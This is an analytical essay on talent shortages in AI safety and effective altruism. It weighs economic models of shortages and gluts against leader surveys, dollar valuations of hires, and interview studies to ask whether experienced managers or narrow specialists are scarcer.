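Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had worked out the mathematics. For a single occupation, let X be the number of posts that employers can't fill at current pay, and let e be the number of posts that growing demand adds each year. Each £1,000 rise in pay reduces the shortage by s posts, because more people apply and employers want fewer of them. Employers raise pay by k thousand pounds a year for every unfilled post. The shortage therefore changes at the rate

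dX/dt = e − ksX

and settles at X = e/(ks). It is permanent as long as demand keeps rising at the same pace, even though pay never stops rising.

Suppose demand grows by 12 posts a year, each £1,000 rise in pay removes 2 posts from the shortage, and employers raise pay by £500 a year for each vacancy. The shortage settles at 12 posts. Pay then rises by £6,000 a year but stays £6,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers react half as fast, the shortage settles at 24 posts, though pay still eventually rises by £6,000 a year. If they never raise pay, the shortage grows by 12 posts every year.

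Many charities are probably slow to raise pay. One reason, in an example from 80,000 Hours, is that a charity with ten equally paid staff would have to give them all a raise to attract an eleventh. But when demand stops growing, the shortage fades. With the first set of numbers, the 12 vacancies fall to about 4 after one year and to fewer than 1 after three years. This kind of shortage would probably last through a boom in AI safety funding and end soon after it.

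Shortages in the model don't depend on long training. If demand for chiefs of staff rises faster than their pay, employers will be short of them too, even though many people could learn the job in months. Arrow's full version also allowed for skills that partly substitute for one another, such as physics and mathematics. A surge in demand for one raises pay for the others as well, even if demand for them hasn't grown.

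### Today's pay and tomorrow's graduates

Long training is central to the labour economist Richard Freeman's 1976 cobweb model of engineers. Students look at current pay when they choose a subject, but the market has changed by the time they graduate about four years later. *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (National Academy of Engineering, 2018) explains the cycle. A sudden rise in demand, such as the creation of NASA in 1958, can't produce new engineers at once, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students, and when they graduate, pay drops and people talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, which leads to the next shortage.

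Suppose an occupation has 50 people, each paid £50,000. Demand rises, and employers now offer pay, in thousands of pounds, of 145 minus the number of people available. Every £1,000 above £50,000 brings in 0.8 more people four years later, and every £1,000 fall has the opposite effect.

| Year | People | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | £95,000 |
| 4 | 86 | £59,000 |
| 8 | 57 | £88,000 |
| 12 | 80 | £65,000 |
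| 16 | 62 | £83,000 |

The numbers swing less each time and approach 70 people on £75,000. If each £1,000 brought in more than one person, the swings would grow.

In their introduction to *U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*, Freeman and Salzman (2018) describe a similar case in US petroleum engineering early this century. After decades of little hiring, companies raised starting pay, and within two or three years the number of graduates began to climb. Two leading departments in Texas tried to limit their growth to avoid a surplus, but other departments took the students. By 2015, oil prices had fallen and there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06, more than the industry was hiring.

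This counts against the claim that specialists stay scarce, because people responded quickly, even in a very narrow field, and overshot. Some gaps that effective altruists announced seem to have closed too. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, cautioned that training more scientists is destabilising unless there are also more jobs for them at least ten years later.

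Overshooting could be worse in a community that relies on appeals rather than pay to attract specialists. Pay falls when recruits arrive, and a careful student can estimate how many others are already training. But a published list of needed skills doesn't change until somebody revises it, and its readers don't know how many others have acted on it. If ten people are needed and thirty start training, they may not learn of the surplus until they apply for jobs.

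According to the National Academy, the cycle is dampened when students look further ahead and when employers can hire people who are already trained. For example, when the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could increase the number of engineers within about a year.

### Hiring from outside

Effective altruists could recruit specialists who have never heard of effective altruism. In a forum essay featured by the donor resource site Giving Compass, Jon Behar argued that the community needs a competitive labour market. In such a market, a specialist's scarcity value could not exceed her market pay plus the cost of teaching her the context.

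Suppose a good tax lawyer earns £120,000 and needs six months to learn how effective altruist organisations work. That costs £60,000 in pay, plus perhaps £20,000 of colleagues' time. If she stays for four years, this adds £20,000 a year, so the cap is £140,000. Her work may be worth £500,000 a year to the community, but a member who trained for five years to do the same work at the same pay would save it only £20,000 a year.

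On this view, many complaints about shortages are complaints about price. Alchian and Arrow give the example of the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*. Households that could no longer afford servants at the new wages preferred to say that there weren't any. A charity that offers £60,000 for the tax lawyer and gets no applicants is in the same position.

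The cap is much higher when hardly anyone outside the field has the skill. Most people who have spent years studying how an AI system might conceal its aims already work in AI safety, so a higher salary mostly moves them from one employer to another. An organisation can hire a physicist or a programmer and retrain her, but the extra cost is then years of pay instead of months. If she needs two years at £120,000 and £80,000 of supervision, and then works for four, the cap rises to £200,000. It rises further if she leaves early. (Todd's argument in 2015 that higher salaries would do little for AI safety relied on skills of this kind.)

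Paying more also doesn't give newcomers context if the people who could teach it are fully occupied. If three people understand a research programme well enough to teach it, and each can teach two newcomers a year, the programme can absorb six a year at any salary. Ngo expected experienced recruits to need less supervision, which would help, but they would still have to learn the field's ideas. An organisation may also be unable to tell a good specialist from a bad one if nobody on its staff has the skill. It can ask a tax lawyer's former clients about the lawyer's record, but it can't check a specialist in a new kind of research this way.

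The cap can also fail when the work depends on agreement with the aims, as Todd suspected in 2015. One of Melchin's readers distinguished between occupations. Researchers spend much of their time developing and testing beliefs about what matters, so their convictions affect the result, but people in operations, human resources or software can do excellent work without a strong view about which cause is best. Another reader disagreed about operations because, in his experience, operations staff cared about the cause as much as the researchers did. That doesn't show that their work required them to care. Payroll probably doesn't require it, but a chief of staff who decides which projects get a director's attention probably needs to share the aims.

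Where the cap does hold, it applies to generalist operators as well as specialists. Apollo Research, for instance, hired its operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the field. If enough people with careers like hers would accept similar jobs, a shortage of operators should last only until employers find and pay them.

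## What leaders of organisations say they need

Employers who have just failed to fill a post know things about scarcity that a formula leaves out. Every year since 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, has brought together a few dozen founders, major donors and other core members. The event was called the Leaders Forum until 2022, when it became the Meta Coordination Forum. The organisers survey invitees but have published only some of the results. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* page lists memos from the 2025 meeting but no survey from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 survey appears to be the latest published. It predates the 2026 claim that AI safety is short of generalists.

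### Very good generalists

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, most of them senior staff at 17 organisations. They chose the skills they wanted for their own organisation and, separately, for effective altruism as a whole. Across the two questions, "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important" had the most mentions, with 41. Generalist researchers and management had 33 each, government and policy experts had 29, and operations and machine learning had 23 each.

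80,000 Hours admitted that the top entry was frustratingly vague and close to saying that employers want really smart people. It took leaders to mean someone who can combine many kinds of information about a messy question and reach a practical recommendation, with the right amount of confidence and in a way others can check. This describes a very good generalist researcher.

In 2017, leaders usually said their hiring decisions depended on judgement, general mental ability and fit with the team. They gave much the same answers in 2018, when 80,000 Hours was surprised by how little weight they gave to specific skills.

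This weakens the claim that one more generalist adds little, though the claim could still be true of the typical applicant. An employer may have two hundred capable generalists applying and still lack one whose judgement she trusts. Neither a count of generalists nor a tick beside "generalist researchers" shows which of these kinds of generalist is meant.

### What they wanted for themselves and for everyone else

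In June 2018, 80,000 Hours repeated the exercise with 37 people, about two-thirds of those it approached. Each could pick up to six kinds of talent, from a list of 23, that their organisation would "need more of over the next 5 years", and then up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need.

| Skill | Own organisation | Whole community |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
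| Generalist researchers | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy experts | 7 | 23 |

Leaders said that both their own organisations and the community needed operations and management staff. The two lists of needs differed most on policy expertise, which ranked tenth for their own organisations and first for the community. Machine learning also ranked higher for the community, and generalist researchers ranked lower. The gap for policy was almost the same in 2017, with 6 mentions for their own organisations and 23 for the community, although many of the same organisations answered in both years.

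This is probably partly because the organisations in the survey mostly did research, gave advice or made grants. Many posts for policy experts are in ministries and legislatures, so few of these leaders had one to fill. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the leaders wanted policy experts to work in government, join policy organisations outside the community or start new ones.

Each column can therefore miss something. Adding up what existing organisations want leaves out work that no organisation yet does, even if that work would be valuable. The community column can include such work, but it relies on a different kind of knowledge. A leader who says that her own office needs an operations manager may be thinking of last month's interviews. When she says that the community needs policy experts, she is giving a theory about how to reduce the risks from AI, and she may have picked it up from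 the other people in the room. If so, 23 mentions are much weaker evidence than 23 independent observations would be.

Leaders named some skills almost entirely as needs of their own organisation, not of the community. Six wanted web developers for their own organisation and none named them for the community. Marketing had seven mentions for their own organisation and one for the community. Leaders may have thought that the community already had enough of these people, or that anyone could hire them.

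### Later rounds

In 2019 the organisers put the same question to 56 invitees, of whom 33 replied. Demand remained high for management, research, policy expertise and the ability to set priorities, but operations fell from first place to sixth. Even so, more leaders wanted operations staff for their own organisation than thought the community lacked them, so some may have believed that other employers had solved a problem they still had. Among other obstacles, leaders most often mentioned a lack of time to manage staff and settle in new hires.

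In 2023 the organisers sent a separate survey to 54 AI safety experts at nonprofits and at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. *AI safety field-building survey* (Justen, Base and Li, 2023) reports the 19 replies. The experts most wanted more outreach to information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Those working on governance put current policymakers second. In their comments, many asked for seniority and for expertise that outsiders would recognise. These answers favour specialists more than those of any other round, but respondents were choosing audiences for outreach, and people with a recognised profession are easier to picture as an audience than people who are good at running things.

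Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed the 2024 round in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, published in January 2025. The 25 attendees rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill across the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8. Attendees also rated management, government and policy expertise, and media experience highly. A wide range of technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training averaged 3.0.

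The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how long a capable graduate would need to learn each skill. It does not come from the surveys. A dash means that the skill was not on the list or has no published rank.

| Skill | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2023, AI safety only | 2024 | Time to acquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, setting priorities | 1st | 6th | High | – | Rated separately, as a trait | Slow |
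| Generalist research | 2nd= | 3rd | High | – | – | Quick to start |
| Management | 2nd= | 2nd | High | – | High | Slow |
| Government and policy | 4th | 4th= | High | High | High | Slow |
| Operations | 5th= | 1st | 6th | – | – | Quick for junior posts, slow for directors |
| Machine learning | 5th= | 4th= | – | 2nd and 3rd | – | Slow |
| Information security | – | – | – | 1st | – | Slow |
| Leadership and strategy | – | – | – | – | 1st | Slow |
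| Media and public speaking | 7th | 11th | More mentions than in 2018 | – | High | Slow |

Most of what leaders want takes years to learn, but much of it is management and leadership, which AI safety now counts as generalist work. The answers support the view that experienced people are scarce better than they support the view that people with narrow expertise are. Context seems to matter less than might be expected. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter survey to a wider set of organisations, and most of the seven that replied wanted at most a basic knowledge of effective altruism, even for senior roles. (Seven replies are too few to settle anything.)

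Leaders in 2018 also wanted people soon. 80,000 Hours asked how long a delay would make two equally able hires only as valuable as one who arrived on time. The median answer was two years, which implies that a hire must be worth about 41% more for each year of delay. At that rate, somebody who arrives after five years of training must be worth about 5.7 times as much as somebody available today. In the earlier example of 99 generalists and 4 specialists, trying to become a specialist was worth 7 times as much as staying a generalist. Allowing for a five-year delay reduces that to about 1.2 times. 80,000 Hours strongly advised against planning a career around the survey figure, since some leaders needed only one person and so placed little value on the second.

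### How much money to give up a recent hire

The best-known figures from these surveys are the dollar values leaders placed on their hires. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money they would need today to make up for losing a typical recent hire, if that person had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Nine of the 27 people who answered valued a senior hire at $10 million or more.

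Typical senior hires were chief executives and directors of research or operations. Junior hires included research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers, who mostly do work that a capable person can learn fairly quickly. If an administrator was really worth $450,000 in donations, generalists would seem to be in short supply.

For senior hires, the answers ranged from $380,000 at the tenth percentile to $20 million at the ninetieth. 80,000 Hours described the results as very similar to those of 2017, but the senior median had tripled from $1 million while the average had fallen slightly. The question had also changed. In 2017 leaders imagined that the person had not been available to hire for another three years, whereas in 2018 they imagined losing somebody who already worked for them. Losing an existing employee is probably worse, because a trained colleague leaves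 with projects half finished.

Readers noticed that organisations that claimed to value staff so highly were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. It mainly argued that leaders had valued people they had already found, trained and come to trust, while the next hire would take up senior staff's time and might not work out.

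The organisations each had fewer than 30 staff, and together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the previous year. Start-ups are usually advised to hire slowly, and Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, had given 80,000 Hours this advice. An organisation that can absorb only three people a year gains a lot if the third is excellent, but nothing from a good fourth applicant. One bad hire can also temporarily undo the work of several good ones. An employer with no use for extra donations would give up a great many of them to keep almost anyone, so a high figure may only mean that money was plentiful.

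80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019) added an example with invented figures. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Subtracting that cost, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the employer. The first candidate produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much. The employer has no reason to hire the third.

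In this example, lower supervision costs might also turn a surplus of applicants into a shortage. If a better manager or training programme cut the cost of supervision to $60,000, the same three candidates would be worth $90,000, $50,000 and $40,000, and all of them would be worth hiring, given enough managers.

One reader of *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* distinguished between senior and junior jobs. In this reader's view, employers would take nearly everyone who could run a research group or an organisation's operations, because such people need little supervision and often manage others. Junior posts would always attract more talented applicants than there were places, since even a full-time manager could not look after dozens of junior staff. The reader worried that a 23-year-old management consultant might hear that these organisations are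 desperate for good people, leave a promising career and spend a long time applying without success.

The person who wrote the question concluded that its framing was probably a mistake, because valuing a past hire differs from valuing a future one much more than most readers had assumed. 80,000 Hours later thought errors had likely inflated the figures, since most respondents spent only a couple of minutes on them and could easily have overlooked what managers would do with the time they got back. A commenter on *Recap—why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* proposed dropping the question because it had needed so much explanation and it was unclear what anyone would learn from a perfect answer.

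### Three prices instead of one

In 2024, Rethink Priorities replaced the disputed question with three others. The table shows the average sum that leaders said would make them indifferent to each of the following.

| Choice | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring their second choice instead of their first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community getting money instead of a new member with the same lifetime impact as such a hire | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

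The first two rows show, in dollars, how easily an employer can replace somebody, which was the starting point of the argument for specialists. On these averages, the second choice would provide about two-thirds of the value that the first choice would. The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought this might barely cover the cost of hiring, so an organisation may reasonably leave the post empty if its first choice declines.

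If specialists are harder to replace, the gap between first- and second-choice candidates should be wider for specialist posts. The published figures don't show whether it is, because they are divided only by seniority. Leaders valued senior staff at four to five times as much as junior staff, probably a bigger difference than in their pay, but the senior group could include both a head of research and a head of operations.

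A 2018 question from 80,000 Hours came closer, asking what Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a particular kind of person to the community. The median was $2.5 million for someone who could get a job in technical AI safety research and $1.43 million for someone who could join an AI strategy team, which is nearer to generalist research. The averages were in the reverse order, at $3.29 million and $3.95 million respectively. Only 18 people answered, so this is no evidence of a gap in either direction.

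The third price from 2024 is hard to believe when compared with the first. A reader divided the lifetime value of a senior recruit by the advantage of a first choice over a second and got about 16 jobs, or roughly 160 years of work at ten years per job. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that it was better to divide by the value of filling the post, which gives about five jobs, a number one person could hold in a career. He suspected that if the high figures were misleading, it was more because respondents wanted to give a respectable answer than because they were confused.

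### Who answered, and what they could answer

The respondents came from a narrow range of organisations. On the forum post where 80,000 Hours (2017) announced its results, one respondent sorted the participants by their organisations' work and counted 14 from organisations that served the movement or worked across causes, 12.5 from those focused on the far future, 3 from global poverty and 1.5 from animal welfare (one organisation fell between two causes). The survey's organiser replied that he had looked for organisations founded or led by people who identified strongly with effective altruism. This was a sensible way to find out what those organisations need, but the results are a poor guide to what the fight against malaria needs.

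The group surveyed also changed from year to year. *Michel's quick takes* described the 2023 forum as an event for people in senior positions at organisations that build communities and fields. The 2024 organisers chose attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, and invited some because they worked in communications, which may help explain why media skills scored so well that year. Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to reach more people by each emailing about 100 organisations, but this wider survey drew only seven replies, and many of the emails probably went to junk folders. Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the 2023 AI safety survey as the opinion of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre happened to know well.

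Changes in wording make the rankings hard to compare across years. "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important" had 41 mentions in 2017. The nearest option in 2018, "the hustle to really figure out what matters most and set the right priorities", had 25. Leaders may have cared less about judgement that year, or they may have disliked the word "hustle". By 2024, good judgement was on a separate list of traits, where it was among the highest rated.

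Counting mentions also doesn't show how many people each employer wants. If four organisations each need one bookkeeper and a fifth needs ten virologists, bookkeeping gets four mentions and virology gets one. The counts also don't show how much a second recruit would add after the first. The 2023 survey had the best wording in this respect, because experts were asked about more outreach "on the margin" and told to allow for how hard each group was to reach.

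Respondents had little time to answer these questions. The 2024 attendees had 30 minutes for a survey that also covered the movement's spending and ideal growth rate, and one of them later wrote that she had felt underprepared and rushed.

Leaders' answers about pay offer a partial check on their stated needs, since an employer who badly needs staff would normally offer more. 80,000 Hours asked about this in 2017. One leader guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Another said that suitable people "just don't really exist". Others worried about fairness to existing staff or had institutional limits on pay, and one thought the real difficulty was training people who could eventually do the work and coming to trust them. The first two answers are consistent with a shortage of suitable people, and the last with a shortage of people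 to train them.

The experts who put information security first in 2023 did not have to say whether they would hire anyone. A reader of the results by Justen and colleagues wanted to know whether the experts' organisations expected to hire ten such specialists between them, or only thought the work important and hoped someone else would pay for it. A security engineer would want to know this before leaving a good job.

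## What people who hire in AI safety say in interviews

A survey respondent who ticks "management" may want a finance director or someone to manage three researchers, and an interviewer can ask which. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, interviewed people who hire in the field in 2024 and again in late 2025. In 2026, other interviewers asked employers and job-seekers about operations and management jobs.

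### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They were checking a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of people to lead research, and found it only partly true. The claim fitted medium-sized organisations best, but even there, people skills often mattered more than deeper insight.

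They divided researchers into three types:

- Connectors link theory to experiment. They choose experiments on the basis of their own ideas about how AI might go wrong, and some of them open up new lines of research.
- Iterators run experiments, learn from the results and quickly run better ones, usually within an established line of research.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects or communicating.

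Experienced connectors and iterators are specialists, and amplifiers are generalist operators with some technical knowledge. But a beginner who hopes to become a connector looks much like a generalist researcher.

| Organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Iterators | Amplifiers | They have a backlog of experiments |
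| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founders have the ideas and can manage the staff |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | They need more managers as they approach 20 staff |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on existing lines of research |

Few organisations wanted another connector, except for experienced researchers with a record of good ideas. One interviewee said that many of the "idea guys" "don't actually have very good ideas". But many people who applied to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors, and yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors. This supports the claim that generalist researchers accumulate.

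One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Like the surveys of leaders, the interviews leave out organisations that don't exist yet, where another connector might add the most. A representative of MATS replied that the report's limited coverage of what new organisations would need was deliberate.

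The three types also differ in how hard they are to train. Iterators usually already have a track record in engineering or academic research, but may still need six months or more of extra training. Connectors improve mainly by arguing about AI safety with people who already understand it, and those people have little time. The MATS research phase lasted only ten weeks, so the programme preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there".

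According to yams and colleagues, too few amplifiers were arriving from other fields or through promotion, even though amplifiers should be the easiest to find. Ordinary jobs teach people to manage and communicate, and organisations had often hired amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Such a shortage can last as long as demand keeps rising, as in Arrow's model.

### What one more manager is worth

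A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, disagreed with the ranking for large companies. The team considered managers its most important hires and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It struggled to hire them because it wanted people who had worked in research or engineering, had managed others and were enthusiastic about its research.

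In reply, yams distinguished between how many people an employer needs and how much each of them adds. In yams's estimate, a manager lets the employer hire 5–10 more iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, so the manager adds as much as 2.5–5 iterators. That holds only if the employer couldn't have hired those iterators without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives. An employer might therefore want five times as many iterators as managers and still gain most from hiring another manager.

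Another reader expected returns to diminish once a hundred people were working on interpretability. But many interviewees told MATS they wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. According to yams, each line of research could probably absorb over a hundred more iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money.

These are rough guesses, but they give some idea of the mix of people the work requires. If a group has 50 iterators and each manager can supervise five, eight managers leave ten iterators without a manager. A ninth manager would let five of those ten start work, while another iterator would have no manager either. In this example, the group is short of generalist operators, who do the managing.

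### Too few people to supervise

The second study by MATS used 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman, who conducted all of them, reported that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but that too few senior people could supervise them. Even organisations with money for more staff mostly hired experienced researchers who could choose their own problems and contribute at once. A few large organisations had the capacity to train more people, but their own headcount rules kept them from hiring.

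This is hard to escape, because a junior researcher who can't find a supervised job may never become a senior one who supervises others. Employers are also wary of hiring mistakes, so they look for people they have worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommends. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations said that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

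Interviewees expected AI to raise hiring standards further. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to do technical work and more people who can judge what is worth doing. If they are right, experience will become more valuable while the jobs in which researchers now gain it become scarcer.

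The three types may also change places. Organisations still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. In 2024, by contrast, interviewees' predictions about future needs had pointed in different directions. A student who read the 2024 results and spent three years training as an iterator would finish in 2027, when many employers expect to be looking for something else. (She might still be well placed if she had learned to choose good experiments as well as run them.)

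In governance, where MATS held fewer interviews, many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works. They might not know which agencies exist or how rules get made, and people learn much of this only by working in government. This is also specialist knowledge, though it has little to do with machine learning.

### How technical a manager has to be

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, which suggested that research management was a substantial bottleneck. Research managers need to be good with people and somewhat familiar with the research, but they don't have to be great researchers. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The jobs are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. We would expect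 this from Ngo's argument about the jobs that friends admire.

According to the article, the field also needed executives, founders and mid-career professionals, and anyone who had managed and expanded a team of at least 30 people could be valuable even without much direct experience of AI. Such a person is a specialist in the same sense as the operations director with fifteen years' experience.

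Kidd had described amplifiers in more detail to Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, about eighteen months after the first MATS study. He compared them to technical programme managers in software companies, who may write little code but have to understand how engineers work. He distinguished them from operations staff, and complained that effective altruists had called everything other than research "operations" for years. MATS had recently hired only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs, and he saw no lack of qualified people for those roles.

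If Kidd is right, "generalist operator" covers one group that is fairly easy to hire and another that isn't. Most amplifiers he knew had technical backgrounds, and he thought technical skills were harder to learn on the job than operations skills. That seems to be a stricter requirement than the one in the article that welcomed executive coaches. How much a manager needs to know probably depends on what they decide. They have to understand an experiment to judge whether it is worth running, but not to notice that a researcher has finished nothing for a month.

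### Employers and applicants on operations jobs

Two people who were trying to move into AI safety published a pair of interview studies in 2026. One had built operations departments at architecture and IT firms, and the other had led technology teams. For the first study, they approached about 20 organisations and drew on seven conversations, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. They spoke mostly to organisations working on field-building and governance, and said they needed to hear from more technical ones.

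Interviewees usually found operations staff and managers through personal connections. Several said advertised posts had attracted few suitable applicants. Someone who matches candidates with jobs said about half the roles they filled were close to operations. But the head of a small, established research organisation said hiring such people wasn't among its main problems, because it had recently filled its vacancy through a referral.

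Interviewees said there were plenty of motivated junior generalists, but they found it harder to hire senior people who had run things elsewhere and knew how businesses, governments or professional communications work. At one organisation, researchers managed people out of a sense of duty. Another had to correct decisions by operations staff who had no background in operations. A third had existed for six years without recording how it made decisions, so one employee had to track down former staff and ask.

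The second study added interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, or had recently done so, and with seven leaders or talent practitioners. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in fields such as law, government and technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One applied for a post managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial.

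Employers report a shortage of experienced people even though such people are trying to enter the field, and part of the explanation may be how employers screen them. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. A newcomer who cares deeply about the risks from AI can fail such a test while a well-connected candidate who cares little passes. A reader with over 20 years in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

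There may also be fewer suitable applicants than it appears. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This evidence deserves some weight because the employer had watched them work. However, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance.

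Interviewees also questioned whether employers were right to leave a post empty for months rather than risk a poor hire. By Rethink Priorities' 2024 averages, the second-choice candidate provides about two-thirds of the value of the first choice. If the work matters for the next three years, hiring the second choice today would yield as much as waiting a year for someone as good as the first. If it matters for only one year, the break-even wait is four months. An employer who thinks the decisive years for AI are close should therefore be less willing to wait. The break-even wait is also longer if the available candidate might do real harm, and shorter if nobody better might turn up.

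### Weeks for context, years for judgement

Several people in the first of these studies said that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the professional judgement these roles need takes years and sometimes decades to develop. If so, organisations should hire experienced outsiders and teach them the context. In the one clear success they cited, an organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and the new hire learned enough within weeks to be very useful.

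The interviewees disagreed about whether research managers need to know the research. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without that knowledge, and another thought that seniority mattered more. The 2024 study by yams and colleagues offers some support for hiring outsiders, since it found that organisations often did so successfully for amplifier roles. Joping Chai's move to Apollo Research is another example of such a hire.

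A reader who had run a small regional AI safety group doubted that anyone could learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. He thought an accountant might manage without the context and be content to remain an accountant, but other hires would expect promotion to posts where they had to choose between strategies. People in AI safety have very different views of the problem, which a newcomer can't absorb from a few bullet points. These hires might also leave for a job elsewhere that required more context than they had.

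*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), a joint post by Kairos and Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety organisations, divides the work similarly. "Hard ops" means finance, law and human resources, where employers can hire professionals from outside. "Soft ops" includes managing programmes and talent, where people need enough context to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. They drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, but were also announcing a residency to train people for soft ops.

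*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of public evidence that also draws on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals, reaches much the same view. It says the market for senior operators offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means sharing the field's aims. It also argues that field-builders need especially deep context, because they advise donors or decide which skills to train. Yet its writer, who came from effective altruism community building, had been in AI safety for only four months. She said a six-month fellowship gave her the mentoring and connections she needed. Her case suggests that a newcomer can learn a lot in months, given full-time study and a good mentor.

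The dispute is therefore about whether an outsider needs weeks or perhaps a year of learning, and either is shorter than the time it takes to become a good director of operations. An outsider with the judgement usually has less left to learn than an insider without it. But an insider has to teach the outsider. Suppose each newcomer needs four hours of an insider's time a week. Ten hires would then take up 240 hours over six weeks, or 1,840 hours over a working year of 46 weeks, which is one insider's entire year. If the sceptics are right, too few people have time to teach senior operators, which is the same obstacle junior researchers face.

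Readers also disagreed about whether experience outside the field counts. The review claimed that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism. One reader answered that environmental, labour and religious movements have built fields for decades, and that the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. The writer replied that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them.

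### Experience under either name

Employers tend to describe a shortage and a surplus in the same kind of work.

| Hard to find | Easier to find |
|---|---|
| Researchers who can supervise others | Junior researchers |
| Connectors with a record of good ideas | People who hope to become connectors |
| Research managers | People who want to do research themselves |
| Heads of operations who know the field | Motivated junior generalists |
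| Policy staff who have worked in government | Technically strong candidates who haven't |

As in the surveys of leaders, the people on the left are mostly experienced, whether their jobs are called specialist or generalist. The interviews give little reason to think a narrow expert is worth more than an experienced manager.

Two findings don't fit this pattern. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that even inexperienced iterators could contribute to teams with many experiments to run, so the field could use technically skilled people early in their careers. Kairos and Constellation argue that motivated juniors can learn generalist work fairly quickly if someone trains them. That would be an ordinary shortage of generalists, but if a few months' training is enough, it should shrink soon after programmes like theirs begin, unlike a shortage of people with ten years' experience.

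### Whose opinions these are

Both MATS studies combine anonymous interviews into a general account. This lets people speak freely about their employers, but readers usually can't tell whether two interviewees or twenty held a view. Combining the interviews also hides disagreement. The ranking for large AI companies didn't show that one team at Anthropic put managers first, and readers learned this only because a member of that team commented.

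The sources are also less independent than they look. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose organisations, and 80,000 Hours built its article around a conversation with a director of MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that it relies heavily on a few people and organisations, especially MATS and Kidd. Its acknowledgements include Kidd and both career-changers who conducted the interviews about operators. Any agreement among these sources that research managers are scarce may reflect the beliefs of a few dozen people who know one another.

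Most of the interviewers had a stake in the answer. MATS recommends extended assessments and mentors' references, which a programme like MATS could provide. The career-changers began with the idea of a fellowship for generalists and said this might have biased them. Most of the professionals in their second study had got in touch because of the first, so people frustrated with hiring were probably overrepresented. But MATS mainly trains researchers, so its reports that the field needs managers are more believable than they would be if it mainly trained managers.

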